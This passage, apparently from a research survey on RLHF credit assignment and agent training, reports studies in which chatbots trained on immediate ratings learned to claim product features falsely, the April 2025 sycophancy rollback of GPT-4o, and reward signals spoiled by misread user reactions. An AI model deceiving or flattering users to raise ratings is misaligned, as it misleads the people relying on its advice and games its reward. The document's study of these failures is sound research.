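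Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. It has also been used to train models on much longer ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO on whether its answers were correct, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that methods without a value network succeed because PPO's value network ranks steps so poorly that little is lost by discarding it.

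The drift penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model has seen and limits the damage from badly placed credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each type of method. PPO worked best with a setting of 0.0001, and VinePPO used the same value. GRPO and RLOO, which give every token equal credit, used 0.003, thirty times as much, after further tuning to keep their training stable.

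## Assistants and agents whose results arrive after the judgement

Value networks, token rewards and sentence shares all divide up a judgement that a labeller has already made. If the answer affects the user only later, that judgement may be wrong, and dividing it differently won't correct it. For example, a customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the chat, before the television arrives, is rating how they expect the purchase to turn out.

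### Rating the advice before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an assistant can influence this prediction, so training on immediate ratings rewards it for raising expectations. After the chat, the user is in a state of mind $z$, which includes beliefs $b$ about the true state of the world $s$. Write $U(s,z)$ for the return the user can expect from acting in that state. An immediate rating reflects the first of these quantities, and a rating given after the outcome reflects the second:

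$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\bigl[U(s,z)\bigr],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\bigl[U(s,z)\bigr].$$

$P^W$ is a world model's estimate of $s$, and it can leave out everything the assistant said. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying the cheapest set is worth +1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects a value of 0. If the assistant falsely assures him that the set has 8K and his confidence rises to 95 per cent, he expects 0.9 and gives a better rating, although the television is the same. Once he owns it, the assurance no longer raises his rating. Good advice still improves his rating in hindsight, because it changes what he buys.

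Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight has to reach far enough. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 99 with no hindsight, 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500.

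Exposing people to real bad purchases would be costly and ethically questionable, so the experiments simulated both the customers and their purchases. A chatbot advised customers on products, restaurants or online courses. It could see the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose an option, simulated the outcome and picked which of two shops had served the customer better. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

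True utility was −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The table gives results for the shopping task with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training algorithm | When the simulated customer judged | Average rating | True utility |
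|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Right after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate judgements learned to claim features that the products lacked, and their customers would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did significantly more damage than DPO. Training on hindsight feedback made customers' utility positive, but at 0.18 it was still far from the maximum of 1. Using the less accurate world model made the results only slightly worse, which supports the argument that a simulator's mistakes do less harm than beliefs that the chatbot can influence.

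Two hundred people then tried the chatbots, which this time used an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5 both before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product. Liang and colleagues used these returns to measure regret, meaning regret in the everyday sense rather than the quantity defined by Knox and colleagues' formula.

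| Labels used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who rated the assistants right after the chat, before the outcome, gave the misleading one and the more truthful one nearly the same ratings. They could not tell the two apart, so collecting more of these ratings would not have helped.

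The study has limits. The participants chose among prepared replies, had no money at stake and shopped to someone else's requirements. All the training labels came from a language model. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people every time, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still match all ten about one time in 20.

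The experiment also does not isolate the effect of delay. The customers lacked information that existed during the chat, and a labeller with the product table could have caught the false claims immediately. Delay is one reason a labeller may lack the facts, and hindsight supplies only some of them. In one failure, a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher without mentioning a suitable one at $770. The customer had learned that the purchase met the requirement, but nothing about the alternatives.

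*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on immediate preferences systematically increased indifference to truth. But it tested the same trained models, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

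The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

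Flattery is visible in the text, so a labeller who disapproves of it doesn't need to wait for the consequences. The testers had doubts before any user had experienced the results of the advice, and OpenAI saw the problem within about two days of release. Delay could still be part of the explanation, since both the new training signal and the trial measured immediate reactions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an explanation that involves no delay. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Under the ideal policy for a reward $r$ with a drift penalty, that share changes by

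$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over correcting ones, $Z$ the average over all answers, and β the strength of optimisation. If every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one and β is 1, agreement rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the original model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, it rises to just 2.7 per cent. A mild liking for agreement among labellers is enough, and stronger optimisation amplifies it.

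This explanation and the one about delay can both be true, because labellers may like agreement partly because they never see where it leads. It's also possible that the weaker main signal mattered more than the thumbs ratings, or that people who leave ratings differ from those who don't. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the update with one change removed at a time, then retrain it using ratings the same users gave the same answers a week later. It hasn't described any such runs. Shapira and colleagues say that the evidence on sycophancy and preference training is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the causes.

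### What users' ratings miss

Unlike simulations, records of real use don't depend on consequences chosen by an experimenter. Liang and colleagues' simulated result depends on their rule that a television without 8K is worth −1. OpenAI's users brought their own problems, and a failure appeared that the company had no test for. But nobody knows the true utility of those conversations, or what the same users would have thought of a different answer.

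Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. A language model flagged conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. In ordinary use, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

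In conversations that contained signs that the harm had happened, users who had sent a message Claude drafted and come back regretting it gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more than average. A later rating therefore corrects an earlier one only if the user has found out that something went wrong, which limits what hindsight feedback could achieve even when it is based on real outcomes.

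Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, their term for a reward model trained on comparisons. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, had Claude answer each one 32 times and looked at which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of harmful answers much. Thumbs ratings alone would have suggested a stronger preference for harmful answers. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody rated an alternative answer, so neither test measures how much harm training on thumbs would cause.

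Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate the same conversations twice to see how their judgements changed. Eight volunteers installed a browser extension that requested ratings after a chat with an assistant, and again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, 71 conversations received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

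Trust fell, but this was the only significant change among five measures (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't survive a correction for testing all five. All 29 clarity ratings that changed also fell, yet p was 0.068, which makes sense only if the test compared participants and few of them had changed their ratings. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and the email showed only that something related had happened. People may also become more critical simply because they are asked the same question twice.

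*Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows how quickly misread reactions can spoil training. A small language model attempted tasks for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that appeared to have satisfied them. Some users complained when an attempt failed, but others thanked the model warmly and left. In two of five runs, the model scored 55 and 57 on a daily exam by day 14, close to the 62 of a version trained using the true outcomes. The other three runs fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered, because one to three failed attempts that ended in polite farewells had counted as successes on the first night. After that, at least 96 per cent of what the model trained on came from failed attempts.

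### Agents that work for hours

A language model can also act as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Someone labelling a finished run can see how it ended, so they have little to predict, but their single judgement covers the whole run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as runs get longer, and calls credit assignment the field's central technical problem.

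Comparing whole runs is slow, since a person judging two runs of 200 turns has to read 400 turns. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent therefore makes the comparisons itself. The agent attempts each programming task several times, and ordinary tests supply a reward. Runs with the same test result would otherwise tie, as two segments without a rewarded event do, so the agent's own preferences between its runs refine the reward, without a separate reward model. This reduces the need for human labels, but an agent that overlooks a mistake while working may also overlook it while judging.

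Training on preferences between whole runs again pushes every step in a run equally. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) criticises methods that treat a whole run as a single data point and so miss what the agent did well or badly along the way. A process reward model instead scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. The step labels can come from people, from sampling several continuations and counting successes (as VinePPO does within a response), or from a model trained to predict each action's value. The survey also describes AgentPRM, which scores an agent's steps for promise and progress, and SWE-TRACE, which scores software agents against written criteria.

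People can also give preference labels for individual steps. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), they accepted or rejected single decisions of simulated characters. The model first learned to imitate the accepted outputs, then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Both outputs in a pair respond to the same situation, so the label applies to one decision and credit doesn't have to be divided over the run. But the labeller must again judge progress before the outcome is visible.

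In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a judge sees an agent's work up to a decision and chooses between two next steps. The paper uses outcomes to decide which of these questions are worth asking. One filter shows only the two options, without the task, to remove questions that anyone could answer from the wording. Another shows how both branches ended and their scores, and asks which did better, to remove pairs where the better option is unclear even in hindsight.

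Outcome labels are easy to collect, but they reward a run full of errors if it happens to reach the right answer (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026). According to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), process rewards cost more and are harder to design, and a policy can still exploit them.

*ProCredit* (2026) compares the two directly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. The usual reward comes from acceptance checks at the end of a run. *ProCredit* also runs these checks after intermediate turns and credits each turn with the change in the share satisfied. If a task has four checks, a turn that satisfies one earns 0.25, and a later turn that undoes it loses 0.25. This resembles potential shaping, with that share as Φ.

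The method had the highest completion rate at three model sizes on both test sets, one of which included apps absent from training. Adding progress only to the score of the whole run didn't help, and neither did dividing credit further among tokens. Discounting the credit of early turns made results worse. So the gain came from putting credit on the right turn. This is the clearest evidence on long runs that using only a single final outcome wastes information. It applies only indirectly to preferences, because the credit came from checks that somebody had written, and people turn to preferences when they can't write such checks. A turn in which the agent reads an app's instructions satisfies no check, so it gets no credit at that point, like picking up the key in the key-to-door task.

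*HINT-SD* (2026) gives written feedback, rather than a numerical score, on selected turns. After a run, an analyser picks the turns where the failure could have been corrected and describes what the agent should have done, such as supplying a missing access token at turn 14. A summary of the whole episode covers only the failure and its cause. The version that corrects several turns beat the strongest rival methods by a substantial margin on two benchmarks, with little variation between repeated runs. This method also used no human comparisons.

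Accurate judgements of steps don't guarantee better results, at least when an agent receives them while it works. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic that interrupted agents when they seemed about to fail. When the critic gave a short explanation specific to the situation instead of a generic warning, Qwen-3-8B did no better overall than with no interruption, and MiniMax-M2.1 did substantially worse. An interruption can rescue a failing run, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. The agents were not being trained on the feedback, so the result doesn't rule out that step-level rewards could help in training.
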